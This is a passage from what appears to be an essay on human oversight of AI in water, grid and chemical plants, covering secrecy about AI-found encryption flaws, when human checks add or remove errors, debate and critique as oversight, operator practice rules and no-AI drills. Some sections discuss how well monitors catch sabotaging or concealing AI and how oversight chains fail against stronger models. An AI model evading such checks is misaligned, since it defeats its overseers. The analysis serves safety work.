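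Three US agencies had already said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit, but a water company has no way of finding out whether they are.

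Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was better placed because it is part of GCHQ, a signals-intelligence agency that has employed mathematicians for decades. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin doesn't report whether British mathematicians reproduced the result or reviewed American work, but either would require people who understand the subject.

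So the method stayed secret, but an official body with no AI to sell could still tell the public that the discovery was real. Intelligence agencies also have interests of their own, since they may want to use a flaw that other countries haven't fixed. A regulator without cryptographers would have had to rely on someone else's assessment.

Publishing results lets far more people check them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. Even when a computer has checked a proof of such a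 result, a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

A developer could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing the method by breaking a new key made by a sceptic. Kangxi's ministers could likewise judge the shadow test without knowing any astronomy. But a weakness that only somewhat reduces the work an attack takes would be hard to demonstrate this way.

The secrecy harmed infrastructure owners less than it might have, because the remedy is public. They can list the equipment that relies on older algorithms and start replacing those algorithms. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, so owners have good reason to buy equipment whose algorithms they can change with a software update.

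Owners don't know how quickly to switch, though. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their switch forward to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Software companies may be able to move faster than a waterworks with twenty-year-old controllers, or the people who found the flaws may be more worried than the official date suggests. The NCSC knows of the discovery and has kept its date, which is somewhat reassuring, but owners can't examine the reasoning.

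Withholding a tool for safety can also keep it from people who need it. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the following week OpenAI said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. This is sensible if some testers defend waterworks, but small water companies are unlikely to be among them.

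The United States has a much older system for controlling dangerous knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it is produced until the government declassifies it. Readers need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The 1946 act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The government later funded two rival design laboratories, which could review each other's work. The congressional auditors who investigated Fogbank could publish what went wrong without revealing what the material is.

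This system has failed badly at times. The commission oversaw the safety of its own plants, and people near its Hanford plutonium works learned only in 1986 how much radioactive iodine the site had released in the 1940s. But the government controlled the nuclear secrets and could decide which officials saw them, whereas Anthropic decided what METR saw and could publish.

### When developers lose track of their own work

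A developer's staff may not follow everything their AI does either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They focus on the shortfall:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for overseeing AI systems. A company may have plenty of capacity and still achieve little oversight, for example because checking costs money.

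Suppose, with invented figures, that AI writes 1,000 changes a week to a developer's software. A fifth of them need careful human review, and staff review 150, so 50 go without it. A year later AI writes 4,000 changes a week, and staff review 250 because they do less routine coding. If a fifth of the changes still need review, 550 now go without it. If the AI had become reliable enough that only one change in twenty needed review, staff could review all 200 that needed it.

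The developer can't tell which of these cases it is in without knowing how many unreviewed changes are faulty. Judging that takes the detailed knowledge that people get from writing and repairing the code themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose this knowledge as they do less hands-on work, much as Bainbridge expected operators in chemical plants to. Automated research may also use mathematics that the staff don't know, and companies may employ fewer people to check it. But AI systems leave fuller records than human colleagues do, people can monitor them continuously, and other AI tools can help with the checking.

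Chan and colleagues describe possibilities and propose ways to measure them, so their paper doesn't show that the gap is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021-2025. This doesn't mean the danger has grown eightfold, but people can't be reading all that code as closely as before unless they spend much more of their time on review. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the research speed-up came from AI, but that is a hard question, and people can disagree about it and still understand their code well. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

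One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the number of defects found in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people had checked it. Another is how often a company's safeguards catch an AI that has been instructed to sabotage research in a controlled experiment. They suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would help a legislature see whether oversight is keeping up, but they wouldn't give a utility the information it needs about the model it depends on.

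### How AI differs from a guild

Guild masters made apprentices wait years to learn what they knew, but anyone can ask an AI model to explain pump hydraulics. Competition also makes secrets harder for developers to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, and they noted in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Neither company could count on keeping such a secret for long, whereas the Chamberlen family kept their obstetric forceps secret for generations.

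The Rupture Brief calls knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails a "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. That fairly describes who has the details, but the AI companies hid a weakness and told everyone the remedy, unlike the Chamberlen family, who kept the remedy itself, the obstetric forceps, secret. Competition does less to open up training methods and test results, because every developer has the same reason to hide them. A utility that changes supplier may still be unable to see this information.

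The main difference between AI and a guild is that some of the expertise is in the model rather than in people. A Murano glassmaker who left for England took his skill with him. An engineer who leaves an AI developer can take its training methods to a rival, but can't explain why the model judged a pump to be sound, because no one at the developer ever knew. The nearest parallel is Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material whose makers didn't know which impurity made it work, and in both cases only research can uncover the missing knowledge.

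Researchers have some advantages with a model that they lacked with Fogbank. They can copy it exactly and ask the same question a thousand times, changing one reading each time. If the advice changes with the pump's vibration but never with its age, engineers can compare that with what they know about pumps. They learn what the advice depends on, but not whether it will hold in conditions they didn't try. AI can also write down a discovery in full, as with the attack on HAWK, so people can study and teach it, but judgement that stays in the model's parameters is harder to recover.

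### What open-weight models can fix

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A utility can run an open-weight model on its own computers, keep the exact version that gave a piece of advice, and test it if a pump later fails. It doesn't need the developer's permission to do this, and the developer can't replace the utility's copy. A regulator or university can examine an identical copy, and small utilities can share the cost. For a utility with capable engineers, an open-weight model is probably the best available remedy for commercial secrecy.

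Giving a utility the model's weights only partly closes the gap between what it knows and what the developer knows. The weights often come without the training data or the developer's full test results, and they are as hard to interpret on the utility's computers as on the developer's. A utility without engineers would have to hire a contractor to run the model and would then depend on that contractor.

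Open weights also carry risks. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or limit its hacking abilities to trusted testers, and users can remove its safeguards. An attacker can practise on the same model that a waterworks uses, trying false sensor readings in private until one produces the wrong advice. If fifty water companies run that model, the same trick may work on many of them. Separate shutdown systems would limit the damage, as they do for any faulty controller.

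A less capable open model may be good enough to rank pump repairs, so the utility would give up little by choosing one it can inspect. For work that only the strongest closed models can do, the utility has to trust the developer, or an official body with enough access and expertise to check the developer's claims.

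## When a human check helps and when it does harm

Letting people overrule the AI can make a utility's service worse, even if the utility keeps good engineers and chooses a model it can inspect. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than its overseer, many of the overseer's corrections will replace a right action with a wrong one. Some grid failures are also over before anyone could read the alarm. Both objections to human checks are partly right, and together they rule out human approval of every action as a general policy.

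### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Suppose an AI system takes the wrong action in a share e of cases. A person reviews every action, catches a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct ones. The share of wrong actions after the check is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

so the check reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

An overseer who catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides one in a hundred of its correct actions can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI is wrong. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the check removes 2.5 errors per hundred actions and adds 0.95, so the error rate falls to 3.45 percent. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the same check removes 0.5 errors and adds 0.99, so the error rate rises to 1.49 percent. The overseer now has fewer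 errors to catch and more correct actions to override by mistake. At these catch and override rates, the check stops helping once the AI's error rate drops below about 2 percent.

As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a human check to prevent more errors than it causes. If the AI errs 0.1 percent of the time and the overseer catches half of those errors, the check causes more errors than it prevents once the overseer wrongly overrides more than about one in 2,000 correct actions. The operator also gets less practice, which probably lowers the share of errors they catch and may raise the share of correct actions they override.

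Some errors also do more harm than others. In the 1 percent case, the check is still worth having if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong override. That will often be true on a grid. An operator who rejects a good switching plan may have to pay power stations to change their output, but accepting a bad plan may black out a town.

Real overseers can catch far fewer than half of an AI's errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a team of AI agents ran X-ray measurements under a person's supervision. The person caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the specialist agents' errors. An overseer who caught 12 percent of errors and wrongly overrode 1 percent of correct actions would do more harm than good even if the AI were wrong 5 percent of the time. These figures may slightly understate the person's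 ability, because a lead agent was also catching errors. Some of the person's catches were also valuable. In one, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one type of structure, although no single measurement would have looked wrong. This led the agents to find and fix a bias in how they chose where to measure.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a check has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced visible failures and sometimes silent defects. When they missed a silent defect, they were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

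The condition also assumes that catching an error fixes it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested this with medical AI that works through a case in steps. When told only that it was wrong, the AI resolved the error in 16 to 32 percent of cases, depending on their source, which is no clear improvement on the 24 percent it resolved without intervention. A detailed correction raised this to between 67 and 79 percent, but a new potentially harmful problem followed in 28 to 33 percent of those cases, compared with 16 percent without intervention. An operator who can say what to do instead is therefore far more useful than one who can only say no, though the AI still needs watching after a good correction.

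### Rare and clustered errors

An average error rate hides when the errors happen. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions and gets 100 wrong, so its error rate is 1 percent. It takes 500 of those actions during storms, and 90 of the errors are among them. The overseer again catches half of the errors and spoils one correct action in a hundred:

| Actions the overseer reviews | Errors caught | Correct actions spoiled | Errors remaining |
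|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 10,000 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| Only the 500 during storms | 45 | 4 | 59 |

Reviewing all of the AI's output does harm, but reviewing only its output for storms removes about two fifths of the errors. To review selectively, the company has to know in advance when its AI is likely to be wrong, which is easy for storms.

Severe errors can justify reviewing everything. Suppose an ordinary error or a wrong override does one unit of damage, but one of the 100 errors would do 1,000. An overseer with an even chance of catching the severe error prevents about 550 units of damage on average, while wrong overrides add 99. But people are worst at recognising what they have never seen. If the chance of catching the severe error is only 5 percent, the average saving falls to just under 100 units, and the wrong overrides cancel almost all of it. Whether to keep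 the check then depends on the chance of catching the severe error, which the company can't measure in ordinary operation and would have to estimate with simulated failures.

A human check can fail completely when errors share a cause. If a broken sensor misleads the AI and also feeds the operator's display, the operator will probably approve every mistake. But a check can also be far more useful when errors cluster, because an operator who spots the first of 90 errors in a storm can take over and prevent most of the rest.

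### When people add something

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

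| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. They didn't test this explanation directly, but an infrastructure company should also expect that operators who can do the work well themselves are more likely to overrule the AI at the right moments.

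Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

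Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That would favour having operators make some decisions entirely themselves rather than approve the AI's, although studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The experiments also varied greatly, and they measured performance only during the experiment, so they can't show how years of working this way affect people's skill.

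A company could try to combine the strengths of people and AI by sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with more than 420 people and a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. The AI alone got 68.9 percent right, and the combination got 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI's stated confidence didn't identify them because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

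Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. But nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, people improved by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public answering questions that specialists often get wrong, so experienced grid operators might well do better on their own grid. A stronger model would also make fewer mistakes for them to find.

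### Failures that are over in seconds

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. AI wasn't among the causes investigators listed, but the blackout shows how little time a person may get to intervene. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, voltages began rising across the Spanish grid at 12:32. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, which cut off several power plants. Those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and disconnected more plants, which raised it again. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by experts from European grid companies and regulators, Spain lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

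Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that pull voltage down, that could have helped. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators switched the reactors by hand and couldn't connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some only minutes before, when the voltage was low. ENTSO-E now recommends switching them automatically.

A more attentive operator or a right to override the machine would hardly have made a difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A company would create this illusion if it put someone in charge of stopping a collapse that takes 24 seconds.

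Nuclear engineers set a minimum time that a plant must stay safe without human action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* tells inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or stop them. Under a nuclear design standard summarised by GlobalSpec, measured response times determine which safety actions designers may leave to operators and which must be automatic. Infrastructure companies could apply the same test to any job they give an overseer by timing how long real staff take to notice a problem, work out what is happening and act.

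The need for a fast response is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI. A simple controller can connect a shunt reactor when the voltage rises above a set value, and an engineer can explain afterwards why it did so.

### Protection that trips on physical limits

When a person is too slow to check the AI, a protective relay or shutdown system can still stop it from exceeding a physical limit. Such a device works the same way however clever the AI becomes, as long as the AI can't change the device's settings.

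The value of a protection system depends on how independent it is of the AI controller. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 days and the protection system fails to act one time in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 days. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a bad sensor that the protection system also uses, so it misses all of those. A dangerous command then gets through about every 9,200 days, which is about 11 times as often.

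Nuclear plants sometimes add a second protection system of a different design, in case one flaw disables the first. The UN's atomic energy agency, the IAEA, reports that countries use different criteria for these systems and haven't agreed on how different the second one must be. Water and electricity companies are unlikely to find an easy answer either, but they should at least avoid using another language model as the final safeguard. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* says that official guidance from December 2025 urges caution about relying on such models for safety decisions in operational technology.

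Protection devices, like human overseers, can do harm by stepping in when they shouldn't. In Spain, devices that disconnected individual plants to protect them helped bring down the grid. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Some plants disconnected below the voltage they were supposed to withstand, and some did so instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The trade site Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

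The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse, because they cut off customers when there is too little generation, and this collapse began with too much voltage. The grid had also passed its N-1 checks all morning, according to Digital Substation. So when automatic protection replaces the person who watches each action, people instead have to choose the limits, check thousands of settings against them, and notice when the grid has changed enough to make an old limit wrong.

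### Using AI to check AI

Independent protection can stop an AI from overloading a line, but it can't check whether a maintenance plan is sensible. For such judgements, researchers are trying to use AI to help people catch more of the errors. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief. People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a true answer in some sessions and a false one in others, didn't improve. When small groups voted after the debate,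 with more weight given to confident members, accuracy was 65.3 percent.

This is good evidence that hearing the other side helps, but people who guessed would have been right 50 percent of the time. The judgment of an operator who was right about 58 in 100 disputed actions would be a poor reason to override a good system. The improvement came from correcting false beliefs among people with no expertise, and grid operators should know much more from the start.

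When a weaker AI replaced the human judge, debate helped one model significantly and seemed to make another worse. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion. A company that has three copies of the same model check a plan may therefore gain little extra safety.

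Critique is simpler than debate. One AI proposes an answer, another says whether it agrees and why, and a judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with weaker AI models as judges. Critique helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In terms of the error condition, c rose and f stayed roughly the same, which is what an overseer needs. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

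In the pairings where critique failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also summarised the critic's objections instead of verifying them. This explanation is promising but not established, since there were only five pairings and none of the judges were human. But it suggests that control room operators should check a critic's objections themselves. If the critic warns that a plan will overload a line when a certain transformer fails, the operator can run that failure in a simulator before deciding. An operator who doesn't know how to do that has to choose which AI system to trust without testing the warning.

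A critic can be wrong as well, and the system it checks may keep getting stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight fares as the gap between the two widens. They had AI models play games in which one tried to get past another, and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

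where the gap is how far the opponent's score in that game exceeds the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

General ability helps more in some oversight games than in others. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and so on. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. If each of four links held 80 percent of the time, for example, all four would hold together only 41 percent of the time. With the best number of links and a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated that the whole chain would hold 51.7 percent of the time for debate but only 10 percent for finding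 a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. The figures were lower still for stronger systems.

These models were told to beat their overseers. A tool that plans substation layouts makes mistakes it isn't trying to hide, which should be easier to find. The result matters more for an AI that someone has tampered with, or one that has learned to hide what it does. A chain of AI checkers would be weak protection against such a system on its own, and it would be irresponsible to rely on that chain alone if the system ran a water supply.

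### Decisions that need competent people

Sharma and Pursiainen suggest matching the kind of oversight to the job. They would let automation balance a grid from one millisecond to the next, have people supervise routine operation, require human approval to restore service, and put people in command during a crisis. This fits the evidence fairly well. People add little by approving thousands of fast, routine actions from an accurate system, and matter more in a few slower decisions.

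Human judgment can help in deciding where to set a power grid's voltage limits. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the standard European limit is 420. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435, which left no margin. AI can calculate how often a given limit would cause a blackout and what a safer one would cost. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and the people who choose need to know enough to question the calculation.

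Human checks also help when diagnosing failures that nobody has seen before. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, and 49 experts took almost a year to explain it. AI may soon do much of this work faster and better. But nobody has measured the AI's error rate on a new kind of failure, so operators can't use its error rate to decide whether to defer to it. People also have to review procedures that used to work. Half an hour before the blackout, Spanish and French operators correctly followed an agreed procedure to calm power swings on the grid, but this made the high voltage worse, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

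The AI can't be the one to decide whether to switch it off. A second system can raise the alarm, but somebody has to compare the danger of leaving the AI on with the danger of running without it. If the staff can't run the service themselves, leaving the AI on will nearly always be less dangerous, however badly it behaves.

Restoring service after a collapse is slow enough for people to do. Portugal needed about 12 hours and Spain up to 16. Power Magazine reports that engineers tried and failed to restart several Spanish regions from local power stations, and had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communications broke down at some companies, and solar generation that nobody could control disturbed the small sections of grid that engineers were trying to stabilise. An AI system that depends on a distant data centre and the public network might be unavailable in these conditions.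 Few operators will ever have to restart a national grid in an emergency, so they can only learn how through practice.

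## Required practice, drills and running without AI

Regulators require reactor operators, airline pilots and grid operators to keep practising. Those who stop eventually lose the right to do the job, however experienced they are. All three work with a lot of automation, so their rules are the obvious ones to copy for people who oversee AI. But the rules count different things as practice, and people can satisfy some of them without being ready for an emergency.

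### Reactor operators

The rules for American reactor operators are the most detailed. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), the government's online text of the regulations, as it stood in July 2026, requires an operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. The operator must hold a licensed position on the crew and be responsible for its duties, so watching doesn't count. Operators who fall short can't resume their duties until they have worked 40 hours in the position under a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

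Ordinary shifts at a well-run reactor give little practice at emergencies, so operators also go through a requalification programme, which restarts at least every two years. They have to pass a written examination and, every year, an operating test. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and faults. Operators go through 12 of them annually, including a shutdown and a loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. One of those 15 is a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant, and senior operators get credit for directing someone else. (A company can replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, approves it.)

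The simulator must respond as that particular plant would, both in normal operation and in accidents. The company must keep testing it as long as it is in use, correct any differences it finds, and show the NRC any test failures it hasn't fixed.

A water company that copied only the quarterly shifts would gain little if an AI system made every adjustment during those 60 hours. The operators would be responsible for the plant but would practise only watching it. The company would need to count hours spent running the plant without the AI, then test what the operators could do.

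The reactor rules may soon become looser. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* includes the operator rules among those that a proposed rule would change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but gives no detail about the quarterly shifts or the annual test. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that separate rules for future plants, including very small reactors, are also coming. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small reactor that shuts itself down safely may need less from its operators. But it would be a mistake to cut practice because automation has made ordinary shifts easier, since operators learn less from easier shifts.

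### Airline pilots and grid operators

American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. Pilots who lapse must make three more under supervision or in a simulator, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Under the standard training rules, captains also take a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator course in between.

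This rule counts landings rather than time spent flying by hand, and a pilot can leave the autopilot on until shortly before touchdown. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions suited, and it issued another alert on the subject in 2017, but both were only advice. Government auditors reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, a failure that nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues did not handle successfully.

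Grid operators in North America take an exam set by NERC, which writes the continent's reliability standards. To keep their certificates, they have needed 140 to 200 hours of approved training every three years, depending on the job, including at least 30 hours of simulations. That minimum averages 10 hours a year, which is less than one long shift. Operators who complete the hours don't have to retake the exam, whereas reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year.

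*Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires reliability coordinators, who oversee the grids of several companies at once, to train their operators every year in restarting a dead grid. They must also hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations per calendar year, with grid companies and power stations taking part. FERC, the federal energy regulator, explains that a companion standard, EOP-005-3, covers who does what when a grid restarts from power stations that can start without outside electricity.

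Each operator at a grid company may still get very few of these drills. Coordinators only have to invite each company in the restoration plan once every two years. If a company with five crews sends a different crew each time, each crew takes part once in ten years. The annual training helps, but a classroom session on restoration doesn't let operators practice making decisions while the telephones are failing.

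### Do these rules preserve skill?

A proper trial of the practice rules would be hard to run, because it would mean exempting half the country's reactor crews from practice. American reactors have had few serious accidents, but they also have strong automatic protection and detailed procedures, so their safety record doesn't show how much the practice rules contribute.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator without the usual steering guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two groups flew different aircraft, which may explain part of the difference. But they were all working airline pilots who presumably met the rule requiring recent landings, so that rule looks like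 a bare minimum.

Casner's pilots did much better at hand-flying, which they still did occasionally, than at beacon navigation, which none of them practised. A rule requiring practice therefore seems to protect the skills it names and little else. Even a named skill can fail if people always rehearse it in the same way, which may be why training in false readings didn't help those pilots. An operator who has practised switching off an AI system after an obvious failure, with a red light and an alarm, may be no better prepared for one that goes wrong slowly.

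### Three times people worked without their systems

The best-documented cases of people running infrastructure and heavy industry by hand began with two cyberattacks and a blackout. None was an AI failure.

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that linked the substations to the control centres, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Field crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres took much longer to repair, and staff still had to operate some equipment manually more than two months later. The companies don't seem to have drilled for such an attack, but they still had crews who knew the substations and often switched equipment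 by hand, which probably helped more than a drill would have. A more automated company with fewer field staff might have taken longer to restore power.

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro, with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, lost most of its computer systems to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Its smelters largely kept running, with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for windows and car parts fell to about half its normal output in the first week and recovered to 70 or 80 percent in the second, but its unit making parts for buildings almost stopped. People took orders on paper, and at some plants retired workers came back to show their successors how to work without the computers. Hydro refused to pay the attackers, rebuilt its systems from backups, and estimated the cost in the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner. The need for retired workers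 suggests that some plants hadn't practised the old methods, and ten years later there might have been nobody left to teach them.

Staff at the grid companies in Spain and Portugal had restoration plans when the grid collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A line from France was live again by 12:44, and the link to Morocco by 13:04. European rules require power stations that offer to restart the grid to prove every three years that they can start without outside electricity. Even so, two such stations in Portugal failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Staff had rehearsed parts of the restart, but they had never had to restore power to real customers in both countries at once.

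In all these cases, people knew almost at once that something had gone wrong. A faulty AI system may produce sensible-looking output for hours, so the operators would first have to realise that they should stop using it. An exercise without AI should also test whether they can do this.

### A 72-hour exercise for one plant

Under a proposal published in 2026, a company would have to demonstrate, with measured results, whether it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, if it had to do so this week. The proposal calls for this because many plans for AI failures just assume that staff will switch to manual control. Its hypothetical example is a high-pressure distillation column at a chemical plant where AI has adjusted the process and sorted the alarms for three years. The crew expects to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer, and discovers that a junior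 operator has never run it without AI except in training slides. This scenario is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how a real crew would perform.

The same column can serve as an example for designing a full exercise. Suppose it has 20 operators in five crews, and the organisers run the exercise on a simulator. They first make one temperature sensor drift. The AI responds by pushing the column harder, and the process starts to swing. The organisers don't tell the crew that the AI is involved, because noticing this is part of the test.

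The company decides in advance when the crew should stop using the AI. Under the proposal, the crew would stop when the AI's data are missing or wrong, when its adjustments make the process unstable, or when the column approaches the limits at which the safety system shuts it down. An operator could also stop using it on suspicion, for example because its advice conflicts with a gauge reading. The crew could either switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice. Switching it off is safer if its data are wrong or someone may have tampered with it, because tired people tend to follow advice that is still on the screen.

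The operator at the controls needs written authority to switch the AI off without first telephoning someone, which the operators at Yokkaichi felt they had to do. The shift supervisor then decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut down the column. Cybersecurity staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision.

The crew keeps the ordinary control screens, alarms, safety shutdown system, plant drawings and written procedures. It loses the AI's suggested settings, alarm sorting, maintenance forecasts and work instructions. The organisers should actually disconnect these tools, because people often don't know which other systems depend on them. They may find, for example, that an alarm list everyone thought was manual goes through the AI's filter. They should also remove access to general-purpose chatbots, or an engineer may quietly ask one how to run the column.

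The crew passes if it meets targets that the company set beforehand. The 30-minute target comes from the proposal, and the others are assumed:

| What the organisers measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time to safe manual control | 30 minutes from the first sign of trouble |
| Errors | At most one wrong adjustment per shift that the crew fails to correct within five minutes |
| Safety system | No shutdowns that the crew caused |
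| Staff tested | All 20 operators within a year |

The result of a drill can depend on when the timing starts. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes, and a crew takes 12 minutes to notice the problem, 8 to decide that the AI is at fault and 20 to steady the column. If the organisers start timing when the AI is switched off, the crew seems to pass with 10 minutes to spare. Timed from the start of the problem, it took 40 minutes and failed. Half of that time went on working out what was wrong, which more practice with the valves wouldn't have shortened.

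The company should choose the crews at random, since a manager who picks the crew will probably pick the best one. It should also report how many operators it has tested. If it tests one of its five four-person crews and that crew passes, sixteen of its twenty operators are still untested.

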